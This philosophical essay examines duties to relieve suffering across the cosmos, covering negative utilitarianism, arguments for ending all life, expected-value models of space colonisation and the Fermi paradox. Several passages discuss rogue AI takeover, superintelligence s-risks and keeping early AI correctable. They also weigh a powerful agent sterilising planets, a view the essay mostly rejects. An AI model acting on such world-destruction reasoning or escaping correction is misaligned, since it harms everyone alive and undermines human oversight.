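The weak point is the move from not creating lives to ending them. The paper compares this move to claiming that anyone who condemns conceiving a child in order to abandon it must also favour killing orphans. An orphan, unlike a child nobody has conceived, has a life to lose. Most animals also seem to want to avoid death, since they flee it and fight it. The South African philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it is always a harm to come into existence, likewise distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. Someone who already exists has an interest in continuing to live, so a life may be too bad to start but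 still good enough that nobody should end it.

Another reply, from John and Sebo, is that exterminating animals would make people more callous and that human life would be poorer without wild animals. This is plausible for humanity, but it gives little reason to spare animals on a planet that humans never visit, or when the killing would not change the rescuer's character.

If animals' interest in living is only one weight among others, enough future suffering can outweigh it. Suppose a planet will have a stable population of animals for another 500 million years, each year of an animal's life is slightly bad on balance, and killing an animal is as bad for it as a million such years. Ending all life now would still prevent 500 times as much harm as it caused, so anyone who simply adds up the interests on both sides would have to approve. The animals alive today are safe only if their interest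 in living gives them a right that benefits to later generations cannot override. Kyle Johannsen, for example, thinks that wild animals have rights, so he can oppose both seeding a planet and killing its animals once they exist.

Rights against killing do not rule out preventing births, so a logger could propose to kill no animals but ensure that the present generation was the last. The comparison with orphans does not answer this proposal, because no animal would lose its life. An opponent of seeding could reply that people are responsible for lives they create in a way that they are not for lives that begin without them. She could also argue that preventing animals from breeding would frustrate some of their strongest drives and destroy whatever value there is in wildness. Both replies seem reasonable, but a negative utilitarian cannot use them, since on that view only the amount of suffering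 matters. The logger argument therefore succeeds against someone who opposes seeding only because it would add to the total amount of suffering.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* acknowledges that its case against seeding planets also counts against spreading wild ecosystems into parts of Earth that are now almost lifeless, such as deserts and polar regions.

### Ending all life

In 1958 the British philosopher R. N. Smart raised a similar objection to negative utilitarianism. The theory implies that a ruler who could end the human race instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do so, because this would prevent all later human suffering. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection back to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own theory that no amount of good can make up for some evils.

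The objection does not apply to everyone who gives priority to suffering. Knutsson lists Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist among the philosophers who have endorsed the objection. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian* quotes both calling themselves members of the "negative utilitarian family". These positions are consistent because that family also includes weighted views.

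Knutsson argues that the objection is no reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, which he calls traditional utilitarianism. A classical utilitarian would approve of killing everyone if happier beings could take their place. The table illustrates this with invented amounts of happiness and suffering on an imaginary planet.

| | Leave the inhabitants alone | End all life | Kill and replace them |
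|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Suffering | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Classical score | +60 | 0 | **+140** |
| Weighted score (suffering × 3) | −20 | 0 | **+20** |
| Negative score (suffering only) | −40 | **0** | −60 |

The classical utilitarian would kill and replace the inhabitants, although they are happy on balance. Giving suffering moderately more weight doesn't change this, and the negative utilitarian, who would end all life, ranks replacement last. The classical utilitarian would kill and replace even the inhabitants of a paradise without suffering if the replacements would be slightly happier. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of a future in which "blissful" robots take humanity's place, though as far as Knutsson knows he has not defended killing anyone to bring it about.

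Knutsson thinks killing is less objectionable when it prevents suffering than when it makes room for more happiness. His examples are putting down an injured animal and shooting someone who is about to murder others. But the animal benefits from being killed, and the would-be murderer is a threat. Most of the people who would die in Smart's example are neither in agony nor dangerous to anyone, and they want to live. Killing them to spare future victims looks more like killing a healthy patient to save five others, a standard counterexample to classical utilitarianism.

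A more radical reply is that the dead would lose nothing good. Knutsson believes that positive well-being does not exist. In his own experiences, even at moments of great success, he finds relief and excitement but nothing he would call better than neutral. He grants that other people describe their experiences differently and that the disagreement may be about labels. Someone who enjoys life has no reason to accept his label, so this reply will not reassure her about Smart's ruler.

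Knutsson shows that the two theories face similar problems, but this does not make negative utilitarianism more believable. One could equally conclude that both are wrong because neither gives people a right not to be killed for the sake of a better total. Another option is to revise the account of what is bad. Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) proposes a needs-based negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. If going on living is a need, killing frustrates it. But a being that never exists has no needs, so a theory that counted only frustrated needs would still seem to favour a world in which a generation lived out its life and had no successors.

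### Why suffering-focused writers reject violence

Knutsson and Tomasik care about suffering more than about almost anything else, and both think that people who share this priority should cooperate with those who do not. Most people want life to continue, so a group that tried to override them would make enemies of nearly everyone and lose the help it needs to achieve anything for animals or people in pain. By compromising, it can at least secure the goals that matter most to it.

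Knutsson also describes a less familiar reason for cooperation. In a large enough universe, some other agents probably reason much as we do and face similar choices. If we are willing to override other people's values when we have the power, that is evidence that some of those agents will override ours. Some decision theorists think an agent should consider such evidence even though its choice does not affect the others. Many philosophers reject this reasoning, but the ordinary case for compromise does not depend on it.

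Violence could also increase suffering. If only humans disappeared, wild animals would go on suffering and nobody would be left to help them. Knutsson notes that even if all sentient life on Earth ended, it could evolve again. Advocacy may do harm too. *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator* suggests that people may suffer merely from knowing that others seriously defend negative utilitarianism, so the theory itself might give its supporters a reason to stop defending it.

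Practical considerations like these carry less weight for a very powerful agent. In the online discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, one participant called replacing existing beings with happier ones "monomaniacal and overconfident". Knutsson then asked what utilitarians would say about a totalitarian leader who could already dominate everyone else on Earth. Such a leader would not need anyone's help, and an agent that could cross the galaxy might also be able to prevent suffering from ever returning.

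Like anyone else, such an agent could still be overconfident and wrong about ethics. It may know exactly how much suffering a planet contains and be mistaken in thinking that nothing else there matters. If it ends all life and then discovers its mistake, it cannot bring the victims back. The same worry about irreversibility supports a moratorium on seeding, but nobody suffers on a lifeless planet during the delay, whereas animals on a living planet go on suffering while the agent decides what to do. Moral uncertainty is therefore a reason to leave the lifeless planet alone and to begin on the living one with help that the agent could later reverse.

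An agent that became certain of negative utilitarianism would no longer have uncertainty as a reason for restraint. Someone who believes in rights would say that the inhabitants' safety should never have depended on how confident the agent was.

### When ending lives could count as a rescue

Whether a duty to relieve suffering permits killing depends on the form of the duty and on what else the rescuer can do.

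| Form of the duty | The rescuer can make the lives good | The rescuer can only end the lives or leave |
|---|---|---|
| Negative utilitarian | Either is right, if no suffering remains | End them |
| Threshold | Improve them | End them, if anyone would suffer beyond the threshold |
| Weighted or classical | Improve them, unless replacements would be happier | End them, if suffering outweighs happiness |
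| Duty limited by rights | Improve them | Leave, except to end an individual's hopeless agony |

The threshold view implies that a planet of contented people would be better empty if one of them in each century suffered agony as severe as torture. A threshold theorist who finds this unacceptable needs to add a right not to be killed, as Jamie Mayerfeld does in his account of the duty to relieve suffering.

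On most of these views, a rescuer has less reason to end lives as it becomes more capable, because it can do more to improve them. Negative utilitarianism is the exception because it ranks a planet of Pearce's blissful animals no higher than an empty one, so the choice between them depends on which takes fewer resources. If improving a planet takes ten times the resources of ending life on it, a negative utilitarian rescuer with limited resources should end life on ten planets rather than improve one, because that frees more planets from suffering.

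All these views can allow killing an individual out of mercy. If larvae are eating a fawn alive and nobody can save it, it has only pain ahead, and a painless death is the best anyone can give it. Sterilising a planet is different as long as some of its inhabitants have lives they would want to keep.

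## Whether an expanding civilisation would relieve more suffering than it causes

A civilisation that wants to relieve suffering across the galaxy has to act through probes, artificial minds or its own distant descendants. It could not supervise them for long, and they might use the planets they reached for their own purposes. The expansion could then cause more suffering than it relieved.

### A wish for the cosmic genie

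In *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), Baum and Owe of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute set this worry aside by imagining a helper with no plans of its own. Humans discover a "cosmic genie" that will grant one wish. It can do anything the laws of physics allow, as fast as they allow, but it can't do its own moral reasoning. So humans may tell it to maximise expected utility, for instance, but not simply to do whatever is right. Baum and Owe ask what humans should wish for.

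A genie asked to minimise suffering could end all life, and if asked to maximise happiness, it could replace humans with happier beings. Baum and Owe ask whether humans should accept being replaced, and die, if their successors would be better in every morally relevant way. They call this the Difficult Question.

Baum and Owe propose that the genie preserve Earth and its surroundings for the life that exists here, and remake everything else it could reach to produce as much moral value as possible. Those who want to remake the cosmos would give up very little, since on Ord's figures even the whole Milky Way is only one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies. The division would also protect life on Earth from a badly worded wish. If the genie misunderstood "happiness" and filled the rest of the universe with smiley faces, life on Earth would survive. Baum and Owe think the case for this division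 is strong but not definitive, because they cannot refute someone who says that Earth should be remade too.

The division does not settle what happens to victims elsewhere, because Baum and Owe leave open which theory of value the genie should follow and what should happen inside the preserved region. They also suggest reserves around other inhabited planets, so that humans do not repeat the mistreatment of indigenous peoples on Earth. A reserve makes sense for a civilisation that wants to be left alone, but a reserve around a planet of starving animals would preserve the conditions that starve them. Someone who wanted to help those animals would also have to wish for the genie to relieve severe suffering inside the reserves.

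### Why Tomasik expects expansion to add suffering

Humanity's actual successors might not follow anyone's wishes. Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues that human values would shape the future only if three conditions were met. A single agent or government would have to stop competition from rewarding whoever expanded most ruthlessly. It would have to keep its values while repeatedly redesigning itself, and its designers would have to care about more than their own gain. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met, given the ones before, the chance of meeting all three would be 34%.

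Tomasik disagrees with people who expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what is right and then do it. He doubts that there is a moral truth to discover, and adds that knowing it would not be enough to make a mind act on it. For example, many clever people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

Tomasik's 70% estimate applies even if humans or their descendants stay in control. It is a personal judgement and counts only suffering, so someone who also values happiness could accept it and still favour expansion.

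Besides the spread of wildlife, Tomasik worries about two kinds of computation. An advanced civilisation might simulate whole ecosystems to study how life evolves, or simulate wars in detail to plan for them, and the simulated creatures might feel what happened to them. It might also use "suffering subroutines", parts of larger programs that learn from something like pain. A company or an army could run enormous numbers of these without intending cruelty. He adds that the largest source of future suffering may be something nobody has thought of yet.

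He also argues from energy, and thinks the argument would hold even if every reachable planet had suffering animals and humanity were committed to helping them. Life on a planet uses very little of its star's light. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and photosynthesis on Earth captures about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, or one part in three trillion. A civilisation could capture far more. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that self-copying machines could take Mercury apart in about 31 years and build enough solar collectors from it to catch most of the Sun's output.

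Suppose a civilisation used all that energy for computing, and a billionth of it ran programs that suffered as much per watt as Earth's living things do on average. Together, those programs would suffer nearly 3,000 times as much as Earth's wildlife, so ending all wild animal suffering on Earth would offset only a tiny part of the suffering the civilisation added.

Simulations of evolution could reach a similar scale. Suppose a computer powered by the whole Sun performed 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating 500 million years of animal life down to the nerve cells took 10⁴⁸ operations. One run would take about 12 days. A million runs, to distinguish typical results from accidents, would take about 32,000 years and contain 500 trillion years of animal life. A researcher interested only in the civilisations at the end could avoid most of this computation by simulating the other animals crudely,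 and those animals might feel nothing.

All these figures are estimates of possible suffering, and they depend on whether computers can suffer. Pearce believes they cannot. If he is right, simulations and subroutines would involve no suffering, and Tomasik's argument would rest mainly on the spread of wildlife and on unpleasant surprises. Much of their disagreement about space travel is therefore about whether computers can be conscious.

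### Whether efficient machines would suffer

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* is more optimistic. It argues that people are generally lazy rather than evil, so they will cause suffering only where this saves them effort. The most efficient ways of solving problems do not seem to involve suffering, so better technology should gradually get rid of it even if people don't care about it, as happened when tractors replaced oxen.

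Factory farming shows how badly the argument can fail along the way. It made meat cheaper by making animals' lives worse, and worldwide meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years, according to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Growing meat without animals may eventually be cheaper still, but it is harder to say what the cheapest thinking machine would be like. If the cheapest way to make a program learn also made it suffer, people who took the easiest option would cause suffering.

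Designed minds may not need to suffer as much as animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list evolutionary reasons why pain may be stronger than pleasure. An animal quickly moves away from what hurts it and lingers over what it enjoys, so it has less time to learn from pain. A single injury can also end an animal's chances of breeding, whereas no single meal can do as much good. Neither reason applies to a program whose designers can choose how it learns. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that designers could avoid most suffering without losing much productivity, so even slight concern for such minds would prevent much of it.

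But designers who do not believe their programs can feel will have no such concern. They might also reuse a program in much harsher conditions than it was built for, as farmers have done with chickens.

### If others would colonise instead

If humans stay at home, aliens might settle the galaxy instead. If they would, the right comparison is between human colonisation and theirs. Tomasik gives colonisation by a typical alien species a value of −1. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that colonisation guided by human values would be half as bad, at −0.5, because humans may be unusually compassionate. If *P* is the probability that aliens would settle our region if we did not, staying at home has an expected value of −*P*, so colonising is better only if *P* is above 0.5.

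This assumes that human values would stay in control. Let *Q* be the probability that they would not, perhaps because competition eroded them or an AI took over. Suppose the result would then be as bad as colonisation by aliens. The expected value of colonisation from Earth is −*Q* − 0.5(1 − *Q*). Tomasik sets *Q* at 0.5, which he suspects is too low. The expected value is then −0.75, so colonising is better only if *P* > 0.75.

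In a further version, a rogue AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) may do more or less harm than ordinary aliens. *H* is the value of colonisation by such an AI, so it is zero if the AI causes no suffering and negative if it causes some. Aliens are as likely as humans to lose control of their AI. Colonisation from Earth is better if

*HQ* − 0.5(1 − *Q*) > *P*[*HQ* − (1 − *Q*)].

With *Q* at 0.5, this becomes *H* − 0.5 > *P*(*H* − 1). Because *H* − 1 is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, which gives

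*P* > (*H* − 0.5)/(*H* − 1).

| Colonisation by a rogue AI | *H* | *P* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| Causes no suffering | 0 | 0.50 |
| Half as bad as typical aliens | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| As bad as typical aliens | −1 | 0.75 |
| Three times as bad | −3 | 0.88 |
| Nine times as bad | −9 | 0.95 |

Human colonisation makes sense only if another species is likely enough to colonise otherwise. The worse a rogue AI would be, the closer to certain this must be, because both species run the same risk of creating one and human compassion then makes less difference to the outcome.

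Tomasik thinks it is hard to be more than 75% confident that aliens would come, since astronomers have found no sign of any. He also doubts that humans would do less harm than aliens would. Our descendants would be more likely to simulate minds like ours, and those may be more capable of suffering than whatever aliens would simulate.

The threshold is higher still if aliens would start colonising later than humans. Anthony DiGiovanni, who published a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021, points out that aliens might need billions of years to develop, and would then find fewer galaxies within reach. By Ord's figures, a delay of a billion years puts 20% of reachable galaxies out of reach. If later colonisers therefore did 20% less harm, Tomasik's threshold of 0.75 would rise to 0.94.

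Others put *P* much higher than Tomasik does. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill as saying in 2023 that someone could reasonably give a 90% probability to aliens settling the solar systems that humans would otherwise settle. Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe. MacAskill's example also supposes that the aliens' civilisation would be about as good as ours. In Tomasik's first comparison, human and alien colonisation would then both have a value of −1, so human colonisation would be worse than staying at home unless aliens were certain to come, in which case the two would be equally bad.

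The same essay combines two hypotheses: that space-faring civilisations will claim most of the available resources whether or not humanity joins them, and that humanity would do about as much good or harm with a given amount of resources as other civilisations would. If both are true, whether humanity expands matters little compared with how it behaves if it does. The essay treats both as open, and the second is especially hard to test because we know of only one technological species. A rescuer who accepted both would focus less on sending more successors and more on making those successors better.

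### Suffering that is already there

The comparison so far has left out the benefit of relieving suffering elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if the universe already contains suffering that our descendants could relieve, even people who care only about suffering have a reason to want humanity to survive. The victims might be alien animals, or things that nobody yet recognises as capable of suffering.

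To estimate how much this matters, they use what they call "wild guesses". They give a 20% probability that the universe is already full of things we would care about if we knew more, and assume that altruistic agents would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing suffering there. They also assume that altruists would spend 40 times as much as agents who deliberately made things worse, and that a unit of resources could create as much suffering as it could relieve. The expected relief is then about 5% of all this spending (20% × 25%), and the new suffering about 2.5%. On these guesses, humanity's survival would reduce suffering on balance.

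DiGiovanni accepts most of these guesses but thinks a ratio of 40 to 1 is far too optimistic. He argues that agents that spread through space will probably want more minds to exist, and may count a growing population as help even if some of its members suffer terribly. He would accept at most 10 to 1, which reverses the result.

| Altruistic spending for each unit of harmful spending | Suffering relieved | Suffering created |
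|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Nobody knows whether the true ratio is above or below 20. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also describe their result as an upper limit, because the universe may not contain enough suffering for altruists to use a quarter of their resources relieving it.

A more serious problem is that their estimate counts only deliberate harm, whereas Tomasik mainly fears side effects. Suppose a civilisation spends a tenth of its resources on altruism and malice combined, and the rest on comfort, science and growth. If each unit of this other spending caused even 0.3% as much suffering as a unit spent on cruelty, it would cancel the whole benefit at 40 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue elsewhere that future agents are much more likely to be indifferent to what we value than to want the opposite. If they are right, sadists are less of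 a worry, but indifference also causes suffering, as it does in factory farming.

DiGiovanni grants that helping wild animals is one of the better reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive, because no other species on Earth could do it. But he thinks the risk of humans spreading wildlife to other planets outweighs this reason. Even a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife would, on average, add as much suffering as Earth's wildlife now experiences. He also notes that machines without feelings might help animals after humans had gone, so helping them might not require an expanding population.

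### Values that spread fastest

The successors who reach the most planets may not be typical of those who set out. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that colonists at the front of an expanding wave would come to value whatever kept them at the front. Jim Buhler, who writes about the long-term future, has extended this idea, arguing that some values help a group expand more than others do, and that the most powerful groups will tend to hold the values that favour expansion. He suspects that concern about suffering puts a group at a disadvantage. A group that refuses to use suffering subroutines, or stops to help the animals it finds, may fall behind one that does neither.

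A small difference in growth rate can matter when growth compounds. Suppose two groups begin with the same number of probes. In one group each probe builds two copies, and in the other the probes take more care and build 1.9 on average. After 40 generations, which is about enough to fill the galaxy, the careful group's share of the newest probes has fallen from half to 11%.

Buhler expects this selection to be stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless the civilisation fixes its values early. A government or an AI that prevented its colonies from competing could protect a concern for suffering, though it could also make indifference permanent.

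The effect may be weaker than it looks. Agents with very different aims all have a use for resources, so a compassionate group might expand as fast as possible first and act on its compassion later. Carl Shulman, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, thinks that agents who wanted to create something good would be only slightly slower than agents who cared only about expansion. A ruthless group's probes also could not travel much faster than a compassionate group's if both were already close to the speed of light. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argues that selection favours patience over selfishness, because patient altruists will also gather power and defend themselves.

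Tomasik doubts that expansion would give humane values more control in future than they have now. A rescuer that expands first also leaves the victims it passes to suffer until it comes back. If it used machines that suffer to win the race to expand, it would cause the harm it set out to prevent.

### Which values a rescuing AI should have

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, 2017) discusses s-risks, which are risks of suffering far greater than all that has occurred on Earth so far. Depending on its values, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could cause such suffering through the simulations and subroutines that Tomasik describes, or it could prevent it. Without a superintelligence, competitive pressure might push civilisations towards an outcome that nobody chose.

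An AI could cause suffering without valuing it. Tomasik considers a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would wipe out suffering animals as it turned their planets into factories, which would end their suffering by accident. But it would also need to do science, run its factories and plan its mines, and it might use sentient workers or experiment on sentient creatures to do so.

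An AI that served human wishes might still do little for animals. One reason to expect it not to spread much wildlife is that people want many other things from land and energy, and on Earth they have usually given up wilderness to get them. If an AI could turn planets into places where people flourished, few people might choose forests full of starving animals instead. But the affectable universe has at least 10²¹ stars, so even one wild planet for every billion stars would mean at least a trillion planets with wildlife like Earth's. Such a small proportion may satisfy someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering, but someone who gives priority to suffering has no reason to be satisfied with it.

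Another option is to give the AI a procedure for working out its values instead of a fixed list. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Tomasik finds the idea attractive because it would consider every moral argument, but he thinks someone is more likely to seize control than to consult everyone's more informed and considered wishes.

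The philosopher Adrià Moret (2023) objects that the proposal consults only humans. If people's improved wishes still neglected other creatures, a superintelligence guided by those wishes would neglect them too, on a vast scale. Moret proposes including the interests of every sentient being from the start. Moret's version fits premise 1 of the argument for rescue better than Yudkowsky's, because no victim's protection depends on human sympathy.

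It is difficult to say what a chicken would want if it knew more, but the same is true of human infants, whom the original proposal includes, and we already know that a chicken does not want to be boiled alive. The number of animals is a harder problem. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that Earth has between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. If each had an equal say, humans would have almost no influence, and an AI could outvote everyone by making copies of one digital mind. Singer's discount for uncertain sentience would reduce the influence of insects, but not of copies that are plainly conscious. A majority could not vote away a fixed ban on causing severe suffering, though such a ban would be cruder than Moret's procedure.

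### A rescuer that cannot trust its successors

Suppose that successors who behave as intended would relieve an amount of suffering *R*, and that successors who do not would add an amount *A*. If *t* is the probability that they can be trusted, and nobody else would colonise space, expansion reduces suffering on average only when

*tR* > (1 − *t*)*A*.

If *A* and *R* are equal, *t* must be above 50%. If *A* is ten times as large, *t* must be above 91%, and if it is 1,000 times as large, above 99.9%. If Tomasik is right about computers, *A* could be far larger than *R*, because successors can relieve only the suffering that exists but can create as much as their energy allows. An agent could have the knowledge, reach and resources for a rescue and still have no duty to expand, because premise 4 of the argument would fail.

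The danger remains even if we leave the decision to wiser descendants. Brauner and Grosse-Holz show this with an invented example that assumes a 50% chance that a suffering-focused view is correct and a 50% chance that our successors will be good rather than indifferent.

| | Indifferent successors | Good successors |
|---|---|---|
| A suffering-focused view is correct | −100 | −10, or 0 if they choose not to expand |
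| A view that also values happiness is correct | −5 | +100 |

If the suffering-focused view is correct, good successors will realise this and choose not to expand, which raises the average of the four outcomes from −3.75 to −1.25. The freedom to decide later helps only if the successors are good, because indifferent successors will expand anyway and the worst outcome will be just as bad.

A rescuer in doubt could limit what its successors can do. It could send probes that relieve suffering but cannot settle, build large computers or change their own aims, and that shut down if they lose contact with home. Suppose unlimited expansion would relieve 100 units of suffering if it went well and add 1,000 if it went badly, while a limited mission would relieve ten or add two. With a 60% chance of success in either case, expansion would add 340 units of suffering on average, while the limited mission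 would relieve 5.2. Such a mission could reach only nearby stars, and someone would have to make sure the limits lasted. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests a similar precaution for early AI systems, in which engineers could give them an active preference against colonising space and remove it once the systems' values could be reliably corrected.

People who fear expansion may be unable to stop it. Tomasik expects those who develop the technology to end up with most of the world's power, and he recommends bargaining with them. Critics would stop opposing space travel in return for safeguards, such as a promise not to spread wildlife or run simulations that contain suffering. If critics had a 1% chance of preventing expansion altogether, they would avert an expected 1% of the suffering it would cause. A bargain with an even chance of cutting that suffering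 by a fifth would avert an expected 10%.

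## Older and stronger civilisations, and why none has rescued us

If every agent that can relieve suffering ought to do so, somebody should perhaps have rescued Earth by now. Animals have lived here for more than 500 million years, and self-copying probes could spread through the galaxy in a small fraction of that time. Yet animals still starve, and predators and parasites eat them alive. If capable rescuers are common, we need to explain why none has stopped this.

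### Murcko's objection

Tom Murcko, whose objection led Pearce to accept a duty of cosmic rescue, doubted that humans were the ones who should carry it out. In the full version on HedWeb, he supposes that the universe contains at least millions of other intelligent species. Most of them would probably be much more intelligent than humans, and some would have goals for the whole universe and pursue them at least as hard as we pursue ours. He sorts these species into three categories:

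- **Category A** has Pearce's goals and chooses the same means. Murcko thinks this is less unlikely than it sounds, because there may be one correct way to behave that most sufficiently intelligent minds discover. The most advanced species would then be best at the work, and humans would probably not need to take part.
- **Category B** has the same goals but chooses other means. Murcko says we should trust the judgement of these species because they are cleverer, even if they decide that the best approach includes eliminating life on Earth.
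- **Category C** has different goals. The most advanced species will almost certainly get what it wants, so whatever humans achieve will be "local and temporary".

Humanity's efforts would therefore be unnecessary if the strongest species shared Pearce's goals, and futile if it did not.

Murcko's advice about Category B requires too much trust. Greater intelligence helps a species predict a plan's effects, but whether that species may kill the inhabitants of Earth is a moral question.

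"Futile" is also too strong for Category C. If humans ended the suffering on a planet a million years before a stronger species took it over, the animals living there during those million years would have had better lives. The strongest species may also be too far away to ever interfere.

### Waiting for someone else to act

Murcko admits a flaw in his reasoning about Category A. If every species assumes a more advanced one will do the work, none will act unless one believes it is the most advanced. He adds that several species working together might finish sooner than one.

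The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed situations of this kind in 1985 and called them volunteer's dilemmas. Suppose that each of *N* civilisations values Earth's rescue at *b*, whoever carries it out, and that a civilisation loses *k* only by acting. A civilisation has no preference between acting and waiting when the chance that all the others wait is *k*/*b*. If this holds for every civilisation and all of them act with the same probability, the chance that nobody acts is *k*/*b* raised to the power *N*/(*N* − 1).

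If rescuing Earth takes a tenth as much effort as the benefit is worth to each civilisation, Earth goes unrescued 1% of the time with two civilisations and 7.7% of the time with ten. Adding potential rescuers makes rescue less likely, but the chance of failure never rises above 10%, however many there are. Self-copying probes would make the effort tiny compared with the benefit for any civilisation that cared about the victims. Free-riding is therefore a weak explanation of why nobody has come. A civilisation could also see that Earth's animals had been suffering for millions of years and conclude that no one else was dealing with it.

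### Pearce's reply from the silent sky

Pearce answers that the objection's weakest part is its assumption that millions of intelligent species exist. Astronomers have searched for signals and for civilisations that use the energy of a whole galaxy, and have found neither. Such civilisations could in principle be detected from other galaxies. He tentatively concludes that no spacefaring civilisation exists within a few billion light years, and that relieving suffering is up to us.

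He allows that civilisations may exist beyond our reach and be rescuing the victims near them. He concedes that a more advanced species with the same goals might take the responsibility away from a junior one. But he doubts that several technological civilisations often arise close enough together in space and time for this to matter.

Pearce's position requires animals that suffer to be much more common than species that can build probes, as they have been on Earth.

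### How much the silence proves

Pearce uses the silence to answer Murcko, but others could use it against the idea that advanced minds feel bound to relieve suffering. The argument runs:

1. If capable civilisations were common and the duty compelled them to act, at least one would probably have reached Earth and ended the suffering here.
2. None has.
3. So capable civilisations are probably rare, or the duty does not compel them.

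Suppose that, if the hypothesis in the first premise is true, an average of *m* able and willing rescuers could have reached Earth by now. If they arrive independently, the chance that none has come is *e*⁻ᵐ. The table shows how far this should lower the confidence of someone who initially gave the hypothesis a 50% probability, assuming that nobody would have come if it is false.

| Average number of rescuers | Chance that none came | New probability of the hypothesis |
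|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 38% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

With an average of three rescuers, the hypothesis becomes very unlikely. This result assumes that the rescuers act independently. If there were a 50% chance that a shared reason kept them all away, the chance of seeing no rescuers would be about 52%, and the hypothesis would still have a probability of 34%.

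The lost probability goes to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they were before. Someone who began with 40% for "nobody is there" and 10% for "others exist but do not act" would end with 76% and 19%. Most of the lost probability would go to an empty galaxy, which is not evidence of whether advanced minds are compassionate.

The argument also concerns what civilisations do, but a duty can be real even if everyone neglects it. Singer thought most people in rich countries were neglecting their duty to the refugees of 1971, but he did not infer that they had no duty. We also can't be sure that Earth has never received help. If visitors ten million years ago had removed a parasite worse than the screwworm, we would probably never know.

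### An empty galaxy

The simplest explanation is that nobody is within reach. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) reviews explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no aliens although simple estimates suggest they should be widespread. Intelligent life may seldom evolve, or civilisations may soon destroy themselves. Rapid expansion may be unsustainable across a galaxy, as it often is on Earth, so that civilisations collapse or spread too slowly to have reached us.

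Slow expansion alone does little to explain why no older civilisation has reached us. To cross the galaxy in 500 million years, probes would need to average only about 60 kilometres a second, roughly three and a half times the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft. A civilisation still on its way to us would have to be spreading more slowly than that, or have started much later.

If there are no other rescuers in the galaxy, humanity has a greater responsibility, because no one else can share the work. If there are none because civilisations destroy themselves, humanity's most urgent task would be to survive so that it could help others later.

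### A rescued Earth might not contain us

Rescuers who reached Earth 100 million years ago might have redesigned its animals or limited their births, and humans might then never have evolved. If so, we could only find ourselves on a planet that nobody had rescued early, however common rescuers were. The philosopher Tim Mulgan mentions a related selection effect in passing in *The ethics of ET*. If Earth were the universe's only inhabited planet, he says, it would be no surprise that we live on it, since observers could not find themselves anywhere else.

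This could remove nearly all the force of the argument from silence. Suppose the three expected rescuers could have arrived at any time in the past 500 million years, and any who came before humans existed would have prevented us from evolving. We could then have noticed only arrivals in the past 300,000 years or so. We would expect 0.0018 of these on average, so the chance of seeing none is 99.8%, and someone who began at 50% should hardly change their estimate.

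This correction is disputed. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, describes the self-indication assumption, which treats our existence as evidence for theories that imply more observers. If early rescuers reached 95% of planets like Earth, only one such planet in 20 would be left to produce unrescued observers like us. Applying the assumption to such observers would again reduce the hypothesis to about 5%. Bostrom notes that other theories reject the assumption, so the strength of the argument from silence depends partly on whether one accepts it.

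### The zoo hypothesis

In 1973 the American radio astronomer John Ball suggested that advanced civilisations know about Earth and deliberately leave it alone, like a wilderness area or a zoo. Baum and colleagues write that, under this zoo hypothesis, the civilisations could hide among the asteroids, suppress their signals or even surround Earth with a virtual planetarium that shows us an empty universe. These civilisations might reveal themselves once humanity passed some test, such as travelling at the speed of light, living sustainably or uniting politically.

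The word "zoo" is misleading, because zookeepers feed their animals and treat their wounds, whereas the watchers would have let animals starve and be eaten alive for hundreds of millions of years. Respect for our self-determination cannot explain this, since Earth had no civilisation for nearly all that time. The watchers would need some other motive, such as scientific curiosity or a belief in the value of wildness.

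Mulgan raises a more general difficulty for theories on which aliens could make themselves known but choose not to. These theories require every capable civilisation to make the same choice, because a single exception could do something that stayed visible for a very long time. If there were 1,000 such civilisations and each had a 99% chance of staying away, we should expect about ten to come. For a 50% chance that none came, each would need a 99.93% chance of staying away. A single powerful civilisation could make all the others stay away by enforcing a rule, but it would then be responsible for keeping other rescuers out.

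Mulgan suggests another explanation for the uniformity. There may be objective values that any rational being will want to follow once it understands them. A civilisation may need this understanding to build anything lasting on a galactic scale, so those that could become visible would all have the same values. He argues that these values could not include maximising happiness, because civilisations that followed it would have filled the galaxy with happy beings and we would have noticed. These values might instead require civilisations to contemplate the universe without changing it.

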